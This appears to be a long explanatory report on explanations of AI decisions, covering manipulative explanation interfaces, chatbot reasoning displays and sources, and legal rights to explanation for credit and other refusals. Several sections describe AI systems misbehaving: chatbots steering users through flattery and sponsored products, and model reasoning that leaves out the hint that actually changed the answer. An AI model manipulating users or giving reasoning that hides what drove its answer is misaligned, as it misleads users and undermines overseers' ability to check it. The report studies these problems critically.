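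Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 were probably the ones who tried to check the model's answers. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He also points out that a business student might defend an analysis against a professor. This is a serious objection, because repeating a conclusion is a fault only if the conclusion is wrong or the challenge is good. Later models may also behave differently. But the advice to check elsewhere still holds. If the loan officer suspects that the system used an old balance, she can settle the question by looking at a current bank statement rather than arguing with the chatbot a third time.

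### Screens that discourage reading

A company can also give an honest explanation and design the screen so that few people read it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, took five known categories of deceptive interface design and worked out what each might look like when applied to explanations. These are some of their examples:

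| Pattern | What the user meets |
|---|---|
| Hidden access | No link beside the recommendation, only an option deep in the profile settings |
| Nested details | A superficial first sentence, with the useful details many clicks away |
| Information overload | Pages of technical language |
| Nebulous prioritization | "Based on factors such as...", followed by a list without the sensitive ones |
| Explanation marketing | An explanation that advertises more products |
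| Competing elements | A countdown on the price that starts when the user opens the explanation |
| Forced dismissal | A pop-up that covers the results, and a system that treats closing it as a request never to see explanations again |
| Tit for tat | Reasons that appear only after the user has placed the order |

These designs are imagined, so the list can't be used to tell how common they are. Chromik and colleagues thought a legal duty merely to explain might encourage such designs, much as privacy rules led to tedious cookie menus.

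Some of these patterns look like progressive disclosure, which also puts details behind clicks. They differ in what the first layer contains and who benefits from hiding the rest. A first line that gives the balance and its date is useful to the officer by itself, while "Based on your financial profile" makes her click through several screens to find the same facts. If complaints or cancelled orders would follow if every user read the deepest layer, the extra clicks probably serve the company.

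In a conversation, the manipulation can be in the wording of a reply, where inspecting the screen would not reveal it. The warnings that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested, described earlier, came from a separate program that monitored the chat. They reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering, but people hardly noticed the steering. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who got warnings didn't report significantly more awareness than those who got none. People flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4 percent of the time and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77 percent of those cases.

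Disclosure alone seems to be weak protection against manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product. A small note labelling an explanation as promotional is therefore unlikely to cancel its influence.

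### Fewer appeals against a court ruling

An explanation can lead people to accept a decision against them, and it isn't always obvious whether that is good. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale when people got an explanation. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

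The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a sense of fair procedure. Feeling respected was the strongest part of that sense and accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation shows that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them.

There is a good case for welcoming a drop in people's intention to appeal. People who lose in court have an interest in fair treatment as well as in winning, and those who understand a sound ruling may avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal. But appeals also exist to correct wrong rulings. People can't learn from a general account of how the AI works whether it got their own case right, yet that account lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point drop from an explanation of the recommendation. Most of the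 effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on information that would help people decide whether to appeal. The study also did not test an empty explanation, which might have made people feel respected too.

### A test: what happens when the decision is wrong?

To separate information from persuasion, one can compare how an explanation changes acceptance of right decisions and of wrong ones:

information gained = change in acceptance of right decisions − change in acceptance of wrong decisions

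An informative explanation makes the result positive, and it should not raise acceptance of wrong decisions at all. If acceptance rises equally for both, the explanation has only persuaded people. Suppose that a court makes 1,000 rulings against people, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The figures are invented:

| | Right rulings appealed | Wrong rulings appealed | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
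| No explanation | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 600 |
| Reassuring explanation | 360 (45%) | 90 (45%) | 450 |
| Informative explanation | 320 (40%) | 130 (65%) | 450 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter. The reassuring one leaves 30 more wrong rulings unchallenged than no explanation does, and scores 15 − 15 = 0. The informative one leaves 10 fewer unchallenged, and scores 20 − (−5) = 25 percentage points. The Dublin experiment measured only the equivalent of the last column. The participants' imaginary ruling was neither right nor wrong, so their answers can't show whether their explanation was more like the reassuring one or the informative one.

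Some experiments described earlier did measure both. In the Delft loan experiment, people who could question a language model adopted its answer more often than people who got no explanation. The increase was 13 percentage points when only the AI was right and 46 points when only the person was right. The score is 13 − 46, or −33, so the chat did worse than an explanation that merely persuades. By contrast, a language model's explanations of law-school questions helped students both when its answers were right and when they were wrong.

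The test needs cases where somebody knows the right answer. A bank could plant errors in practice files, and a court could try out its explanations on old rulings that a higher court has since upheld or overturned. Eiband and colleagues suggest also giving one group an empty explanation. If it changes acceptance as much as the real one does, the content of the real one isn't causing the change.

A decision can also be right for a bad reason. The bail model that used race and gender was correct for 83 percent of the defendants in the researchers' test. An explanation that left out race could still help people predict those outcomes, and could therefore pass a test that measured only accuracy. Whoever runs the test has to count a decision made on forbidden grounds as wrong, even if the prediction comes true.

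Whether an explanation passes this test doesn't depend on the designer's intent. A letter that makes people accept refusals based on a missing account does the same damage whether or not its designer meant well. Intent does matter for blame, and it matters once the results are known. If a bank finds that its letter suppresses justified complaints and keeps sending it because complaints are expensive, the bank is now manipulating people deliberately.

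### Withholding an explanation can manipulate too

Leaving out explanations does not fully protect users from being misled, because they still see the decision, which is persuasive by itself. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, removing the deceptive explanations would have left about 70 percent of the effect on belief in place.

Leaving out an explanation can also mislead people. Chromik and colleagues point out that users who know the law requires explanations of AI decisions may take a missing explanation as a sign that no algorithm was involved. An applicant who believes a person read her file and judged her unsuitable has no reason to ask whether a system used the wrong balance.

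Whoever decides whether to explain a decision often benefits from not explaining it. A lender has the same reason to avoid awkward explanations as the participants with a repayment bonus in Chan's experiment, and it can also leave explanations out of the interface entirely.

The test also applies to giving no explanation. In the invented court example, people without an explanation appealed 60 percent of right rulings and 60 percent of wrong ones, so having none didn't help them tell the two apart either. They appealed more of the wrong rulings than people who got the reassuring explanation, but they also made 120 more appeals against right ones. A court might reasonably prefer either result, but the informative explanation led to more appeals against wrong rulings and fewer against right ones than both alternatives.

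## What do users learn from a chatbot's displayed reasoning and sources?

A chatbot's displayed reasoning can show users how it interpreted their question and what it assumed, but it doesn't reliably explain why they got a particular answer. It is also usually a summary of the original reasoning. To check a fact, users need a source they can open. But in records of real conversations, chatbots appealed to research or experts far more often than they gave a web address.

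### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

Many current language models generate text before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In it, a model may restate the question, try an approach, check the result and start again. Claude then uses this text to produce its answer, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*.

Anthropic at first showed users Claude's reasoning "in raw form", partly to make its answers easier to check. It no longer does. Developers who build products on Claude can get only a summary written by a different model, which Anthropic describes as a way to prevent misuse. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is off unless developers turn it on, so a bank's customer chatbot built on one of these models would show no reasoning by default. In the Claude app, users can click a closed "Thinking" section above the answer to read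 what Anthropic also calls a summary. For older models, Anthropic's *Using extended thinking* warned that this section could break off early if safety systems flagged the rest as risky.

ChatGPT shows a summary too. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight models, explains that a second model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. The guide advises other developers not to show users the raw text, which might also reveal the developer's own instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which covers an earlier model, a "Thinking trace" always appeared if the user had chosen the Thinking mode, but it might not appear if ChatGPT had switched to that mode by itself and the reasoning was brief. The current guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention a trace.

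OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe another change, from October 2026. GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add to the answer. Reasoning that comes after the first paragraph can't have produced it, so users can't assume that all the displayed reasoning contributed to every part of the answer.

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers get Gemini's original reasoning only in encrypted form, but they can switch on a summary of it. In the Gemini app, a Sources button appears below some answers. If the button is missing, Gemini provided no links for that answer, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*.

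### Why the reasoning may not explain the answer

A model draws on its working text, but something else can change the answer without appearing there. A planted hint can reveal this. In an invented case, a loan officer tests a chatbot on one applicant's file:

1. She asks 20 times whether to approve the loan, each time in a new chat. The answer is "approve" 19 times.
2. She adds a colleague's comment to the file, "Looks like a refusal to me", and asks another 20 times. The answer is "refuse" 17 times.
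3. She reads the reasoning behind the refusals. It cites the $4,000 balance and the $50,000 income, and never mentions the comment.

The comment can explain why the answers changed, but the balance and the income can't, because they were in the file from the start. Yet everything in the reasoning is true and relevant, and an officer who saw only one of the refusals couldn't tell that anything was missing.

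With many files, researchers could calculate how often a model admits to using such a hint:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint

If the comment changed the answer for 40 files and the reasoning mentioned the comment for 12 of those files, the rate would be 30 percent. A high rate for colleagues' comments would not guarantee a high rate for other influences, such as an applicant's name.

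*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites research on faithful reasoning going back to 2023, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and others, 2025). Rates from that period apply to models that companies have since replaced. Outsiders can't measure a comparable rate for today's Claude models because Anthropic gives them only summaries of the reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention the colleague's comment, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summarizer may have dropped it.

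Displayed reasoning can still be useful if readers can check it for themselves. Anthropic's guide for developers includes a summary of how Claude found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is therefore 21. Anyone who knows the method can confirm each line, and the proof holds no matter how the model found the answer. A recommendation to refuse a loan can't be proved correct the way this answer or a route through a maze can, so the loan officer has more reason to care whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the recommendation.

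### Mistakes in the reasoning

People often overlook mistakes in displayed reasoning, especially missing steps. Park and colleagues showed 800 online workers one case each: an image, a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely". They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

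| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5 percent reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4 percent who seemed to notice a missing step were probably guessing. Ordinary users may notice missing steps even less often, because nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error. However, some participants may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to mention.

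People who missed an error in the system's reasoning trusted it almost as much as people who were shown reasoning without errors, with average trust ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who spotted an error gave an average rating of 1.99. Spotting the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for a mistake.

A confident tone made people less critical but didn't make them more trusting. With confident wording, 40.5 percent reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 50.4 percent with hedged wording. These percentages seem to include the cases without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for missing steps. Average trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, so a company that tested its chatbot's tone with a trust questionnaire would have missed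 the problem.

Missing steps are a particular problem for summaries, which leave things out on purpose. They were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six AI models. Having a second AI check the reasoning only partly solves this. When the same six models checked the altered reasoning, they also caught missing steps less often than contradictions or inventions. In a further test, telling the checker to look specifically for missing steps raised the detection rate to 90 percent, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

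### Reasoning that users can edit

If users can change the reasoning before the model answers, they can correct a wrong assumption. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called Hippo, which turns the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics that people can edit, delete or extend. It also stops at some points to ask for information, such as the user's budget when they want to know where to travel. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

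Sixteen people each tried Hippo and a plain version that let them edit the reasoning as ordinary text. They asked for advice on dilemmas such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who refuse help. On average, they rated their control at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain version, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. They also felt more confident in their decisions with Hippo.

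Participants did not become significantly more cautious about the answer with Hippo. Seven were more cautious, seven were less cautious and two were the same. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer more because it would reflect the feedback they had given. That may be reasonable for a personal dilemma, where the user has information about the family that the model lacks. But the dilemmas had no right answers and participants rated themselves, so the study can't show that editing led to better decisions.

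Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo asked them a question. One said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." All 16 used chatbots more than once a week, but before the study nine had rarely looked at a chatbot's reasoning and two never had. Few of these people would have benefited from a panel they had to open and search for wrong assumptions, but they would have seen a direct question about their budget.

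Hippo also highlights the parts of the reasoning that relate to each sentence in the answer. Another model, GPT-4o, chooses these links by judging whether one piece of text supports the other. The links help people navigate the reasoning, but a step can support a sentence without having produced it.

### Sources matched to claims

Detailed evidence can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence from scientific papers. It marks both claims that the papers don't support and points that the answer left out. They compared it with ordinary citations, which opened the relevant passage when clicked.

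The results cover 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each used both interfaces to improve 300-word AI drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft summarized the papers together, and the other defended one of them against criticism.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
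| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. Trust fell, but people kept about as much of the AI's text as before. More than half mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant reported relying more on the AI as a result. Others found the screen cluttered.

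The similarity score is a crude measure of reliance because it doesn't measure whether the text people kept was right. One participant checked the draft by asking the chatbot questions and then changed nothing. This person would get the same score as someone who kept the draft without reading it. Both interfaces linked to the papers, so the experiment compared two ways of showing sources and didn't test whether showing sources is better than showing none.

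Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations tended to make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on wrong ones. This agrees with the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, in which people who could open the evidence were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

### What people do in real conversations

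Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, whereas experiments give people sources and a reason to check them. Each answer was paired with the user's next message. One set of conversations had been shared publicly by users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers use theirs. All the data predates November 2025.

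In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of these answers. Questioning meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and disputing meant saying the answer was wrong or offering a different one. An AI model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its question and dispute labels.

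Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most critical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71 percent of answers. This group included 14.0 percent of conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2 percent of conversations about writing.

Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for language that invoked an authority, such as "research" or "experts". They found it in 31.9 percent of the answers, while only 1.33 percent contained an explicit web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address. When the researchers checked a small sample of the phrases their program had found, only two-thirds invoked an authority. Allowing for this, such language was still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

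The records may not include every link that users saw. Even for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, only 0.5 percent of the recorded answers contain a web address, so the 1.33 percent probably understates how often people had a link to open. The records also don't show whether anyone clicked a link or checked a claim elsewhere, so someone who looked up the answer, found it correct and moved on would count as having accepted it without question.

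Chatbots' expressions of doubt were only weakly associated with what users did next. When an answer sounded uncertain, the ratio of users who questioned it to users who accepted it was 1.10 times as high as for other answers. The ratio of users who disputed it to users who accepted it was 1.04 times as high. These are correlations, which may arise because chatbots sound uncertain on the same topics that make users doubtful. Displayed reasoning had no consistent association with users' reactions. It was associated more with disputes than with questions in the publicly shared conversations, but more with questions than with disputes in the other collection.

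### A closed panel or a source that opens

Biswas and Lin illustrate the difference between a claim of authority and actual evidence with an invented answer: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Suppose the deadline in the notice is actually Monday. A reasoning summary might read, "The user wants the deadline. The official notice gives it as Friday." Even a careful reading of the summary wouldn't help the user, because it repeats the mistake and sounds as if somebody has checked. A link to the notice would let the user find the right date in seconds.

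Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" relies on the same system that made the mistake. The consequences can be serious. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin also mention, lawyers submitted court rulings that an AI system had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them. Searching a legal database for the rulings would have exposed the problem, but a summary of the system's reasoning might have described them as convincingly as the answer did.

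A linked page may not support the chatbot's claim, and Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased people's trust even when the support was weak. Users can check the claim only if they open the source and find the relevant passage, so a link to the sentence that states an agency's deadline is more useful than a link to the agency's home page.

The panel is more useful when the mistake concerns the user's own situation. If the summary reads, "The user is probably applying for the spring programme", someone applying for the autumn programme can see that the answer is about the wrong deadline. They might not learn this from the notice, because Friday could be the correct date for spring. But most users would have to open the panel to find out, and participants in the Hippo study rarely did. The chatbot could instead state the assumption in the answer, as in "For the spring programme,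 applications close on Friday", and link to that line of the notice.

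## What explanation is owed to people whom an AI decision affects?

When an AI system contributes to a refusal, the person should be able to learn which facts about them it used, how those facts affected the result and how to challenge it. European law now requires most of this, but usually only if the person asks. American lenders must give, or offer to give, reasons for a refusal, but a lawful reason can be as short as two words. Neither approach will correct many mistakes unless someone with the power to change the decision reviews the case.

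### Why the applicant needs something different

A loan applicant didn't choose the scoring system and, unlike the loan officer, doesn't see hundreds of other cases that would show her when its labels tend to be wrong. But she may know things the bank doesn't, such as that she has $20,000 in a second account. If that account is missing from her file, neither she nor the bank can find the mistake alone, so the bank's decision letter should state the balance it used.

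### What affected people ask

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people for *Information That Matters*, recruiting them through a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each participant considered either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Participants could question a researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system.

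People asked about the data, how the system worked, how others would use it and who was behind it. When they thought the risks were high, they particularly wanted to know why someone had introduced the system and for what purpose, which a chart of balances and incomes can't show. Their confidence in their vote tended to rise after the explanations. But some still felt they didn't fully understand and couldn't say what was missing, so a letter that merely invites questions would be little use to them.

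The job-seeker algorithm was a real Austrian project that never went into regular use. Employment consultants could have overridden its scores, but only by giving a reason, so agreeing with a score would have been easier than overriding it. A job-seeker might want to know about that rule as much as about their own score. However, the participants were voting on a policy, and nobody had refused them anything. Someone who has just been refused a loan probably cares more about their own case.

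Some people want flexibility more than explanations. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared imaginary systems, including one for credit scoring, that traded accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight. They thought AI was good at applying rigid criteria but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They feared losing what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria. For example, an applicant whose balance is low because she has just paid for a funeral wants someone to take that into account, even though she doesn't dispute the figure.

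People can also have sensible reasons not to want an explanation. Woodruff and colleagues cite British citizens' juries, in which ordinary people spend days hearing evidence on a policy question. The jurors thought accuracy mattered more than explanations in healthcare, but not in the other situations they considered. Schmude and colleagues discuss "outsourcing", in which people leave what they don't understand to someone else. Someone who can easily get the same thing elsewhere may not care why one company turned them down.

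### A refused phone contract

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision.

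The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the GDPR, also requires companies that make these decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". They must do so without being asked when they collect someone's data. People can also request the information later under the right of access in Article 15. For years, it was unclear how much a company had to reveal in response to such a request.

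The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data that the agency disclosed to CK indicated very good creditworthiness, according to heise online's *ECJ*, so she couldn't tell why she had failed the assessment. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reports that the agency said it had calculated her score from certain sociodemographic data, all weighted equally.

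In 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. CK then tried to enforce that ruling before the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had an unusually detailed list of what she should receive. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, describes the list:

1. The data behind each factor in the score.
2. The formula.
3. The value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor.
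4. The ranges within which different data got the same value.
5. The scores that the same rule had given other people in the six months before and after hers.

With the first four, CK or an expert could have recalculated her score. With the fifth, she could have seen whether it was unusual.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company must do this even if its system is complicated.

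The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation is not enough. The judgment sets a minimum for ordinary readers. People with expert help may want more, since a consumer group with a statistician, for example, could learn more from the algorithm than from a plain letter.

The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to give people a counterfactual explanation, telling them how much the result would have changed with different data. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, presents this as part of the requirement, but the press release describes it only as one possible method. A counterfactual alone might not have helped CK much, because she had seen her data and they looked good. The problem seemed to lie in how the agency had used them.

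Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An authority may therefore be able to examine details that the applicant never sees. The CJEU also ruled that Austria could not automatically refuse access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

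The CJEU interprets the law but doesn't decide the dispute, so the case then went back to Vienna. More than five years had passed since the first ruling in CK's favour, and few people would persist that long over a contract worth €120 a year.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights organisation EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the limits on automated decisions. When EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, described the plans in 2026, the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and the existing rules were still in force.

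### When a loan officer makes the final decision

The word "solely" may exclude the loan example, because an officer reads the file before she refuses. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, partly resolved this problem. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

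The applicant has a good claim to an explanation under the GDPR if the officer follows every label, but a weaker one if the officer weighs the label against everything else in the file. The applicant can't see which the officer did, so she may not know whether she has a right to an explanation until she asks for one.

European rules on consumer credit avoid the problem. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data. It doesn't matter whether a person makes the final decision. Under Article 18, the European Union's *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), the applicant can ask the lender for:

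- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to give her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender has to tell her about the refusal without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that, along with her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The lender must provide all this without being asked, but she has to request the explanation. Article 18 also bars lenders from using social networks as a source, so an explanation that listed her posts would give her grounds for a complaint.

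### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a similar right for decisions outside lending. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

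The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably matter less to a loan applicant than to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing an AI's ranking.

In July 2026, an amendment postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The European Union's amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. The law firm Steptoe likewise notes in its summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same. So the right already applies in law.

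Article 86 may be hard to use before 2 December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed until then. A company could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 does not yet cover anything. A rejected applicant could reply that the list already exists and that Article 86 refers to it directly.

The amendment also postpones the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask about it. Developers have until the same date to supply instructions that help organisations interpret the system's output. An employer might therefore owe an explanation that it isn't yet equipped to give.

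It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies to older systems. The European Union's amending regulation confirms a grace period for types of high-risk system on the market before the relevant rules start. Companies can keep using them without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A company might claim that this also exempts it from Article 86, even after December 2027.

The applicant has the better argument about the starting date, because lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the list of postponed rules and did not. But the company's argument is strong enough that few people are likely to get an explanation through Article 86 alone in the next year.

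### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether or not they use a computer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

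The reasons can still be brief. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

The commentary also accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the cut-off. In the loan example, with invented figures for applicants who barely qualify, the two comparisons give different results:

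| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who barely qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | −22 | −13 |
| Income | −6 | +2 |
| Age | +3 | +1 |
| Total | −25 (from 65 to 40) | −10 (from 50 to 40) |

On the first comparison, the notice would give her balance and her income as reasons. On the second, it would give only her balance, because her income is slightly higher than that of people who barely qualify for the loan. Both notices would be accurate, but the first might lead her to spend a year trying to earn more when she needed to save.

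Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful for finding mistakes. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The person then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors in it. The report would show a missing payment record, whereas "payment history" on a notice could refer to many different problems.

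Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers AI in lending, hiring, housing and other important decisions. In 2025, the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Because the law has been unsettled, the 2024 text is a better guide to what legislators wanted than to what a Colorado lender must do today. The 2024 text required organisations to automatically tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how far the AI had contributed and what types of data it had used. People could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. This would have combined the automatic reasons of American credit law with the human review of the European rules.

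### Ignoring a notice and giving up a right

People who don't read a notice have not agreed to the decision, but they may still lose something through delay:

| Rule | What the person gets automatically | What they have to request | If they ignore the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | General information about automated decisions | An explanation of their own result, human involvement | They can still ask while the company holds their data |
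| EU consumer credit directive | News of the refusal, of any automated processing and of how to contest it | An explanation and a review | Article 18 sets no deadline, but national law might |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing under this article | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 sets no deadline |
| US credit law | Specific reasons, or notice of the right to request them | The reasons, if the lender left them out | The right to request reasons lapses after 60 days |
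| Colorado's 2024 text | The principal reasons, the AI's role and the types of data | Correction of data and an appeal | The decision stands, uncorrected |

In the United States, the effect of ignoring a lender's notice depends on whether it states the reasons for the decision or only offers to provide them. If it states them, the applicant can still read them a year later. If it only offers them, after two months she loses the right to demand them, even though she never decided to give it up and may not have known she had it.

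Even someone who explicitly consents to an automated decision keeps the right to contest it under the GDPR, because the European Union attached that safeguard to the consent exception. A bank can therefore let an applicant click "Skip the reasons" and close the page, but it should keep the explanation available and show the appeal deadline where she will see it without opening anything.

The right to an explanation also helps people who never exercise it. A bank that may have to explain any refusal must record what data it used and how, and its auditors or a regulator can then examine those records.

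### Can a lawful explanation reveal a mistake?

A company can meet its legal duties and still leave a mistake hidden. A notice that gives "account balance" as the reason satisfies American law, but the applicant with $24,000 in two accounts can't tell that the bank counted only $4,000. She may conclude that the bank wants richer customers. A European bank might use a counterfactual and tell her that she needed a balance of $14,000. She has more than that, so she would suspect a mistake, but only if she realised that the bank meant the total across her accounts.

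Günther and colleagues pointed out that an applicant can make the changes described in an accurate counterfactual explanation and still be rejected when she reapplies. Guillem Izquierdo argues in *Los derechos del consumidor* that the credit directive's safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers.

Discrimination is even harder to detect from a letter about a single case, which is why the Vienna court's fifth item, other people's scores, was so ambitious.

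The best reply to this objection is that the explanation was meant to work with other safeguards. The CJEU ruled that the explanation's main purpose is to let people use their rights to state their view and contest the decision. The credit directive lists the explanation together with the applicant's response and the review. The applicant only has to notice something that justifies another look, not prove that the score was wrong. The reviewer can then examine records that she can't see.

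A rough calculation shows how much the steps depend on one another:

wrong refusals corrected = wrong refusals × share who read the letter × share of those who spot the problem × share of those who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 200 people. If 60 percent read the letter, half of those spot the problem, half of those appeal and 80 percent of the appeals succeed, the bank corrects 24 refusals. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison:

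| Change | Refusals corrected, of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Clearer letter: 80% spot the problem | 38 |
| Weak review: 20% of appeals succeed | 6 |
| Clearer letter and weak review | 10 |
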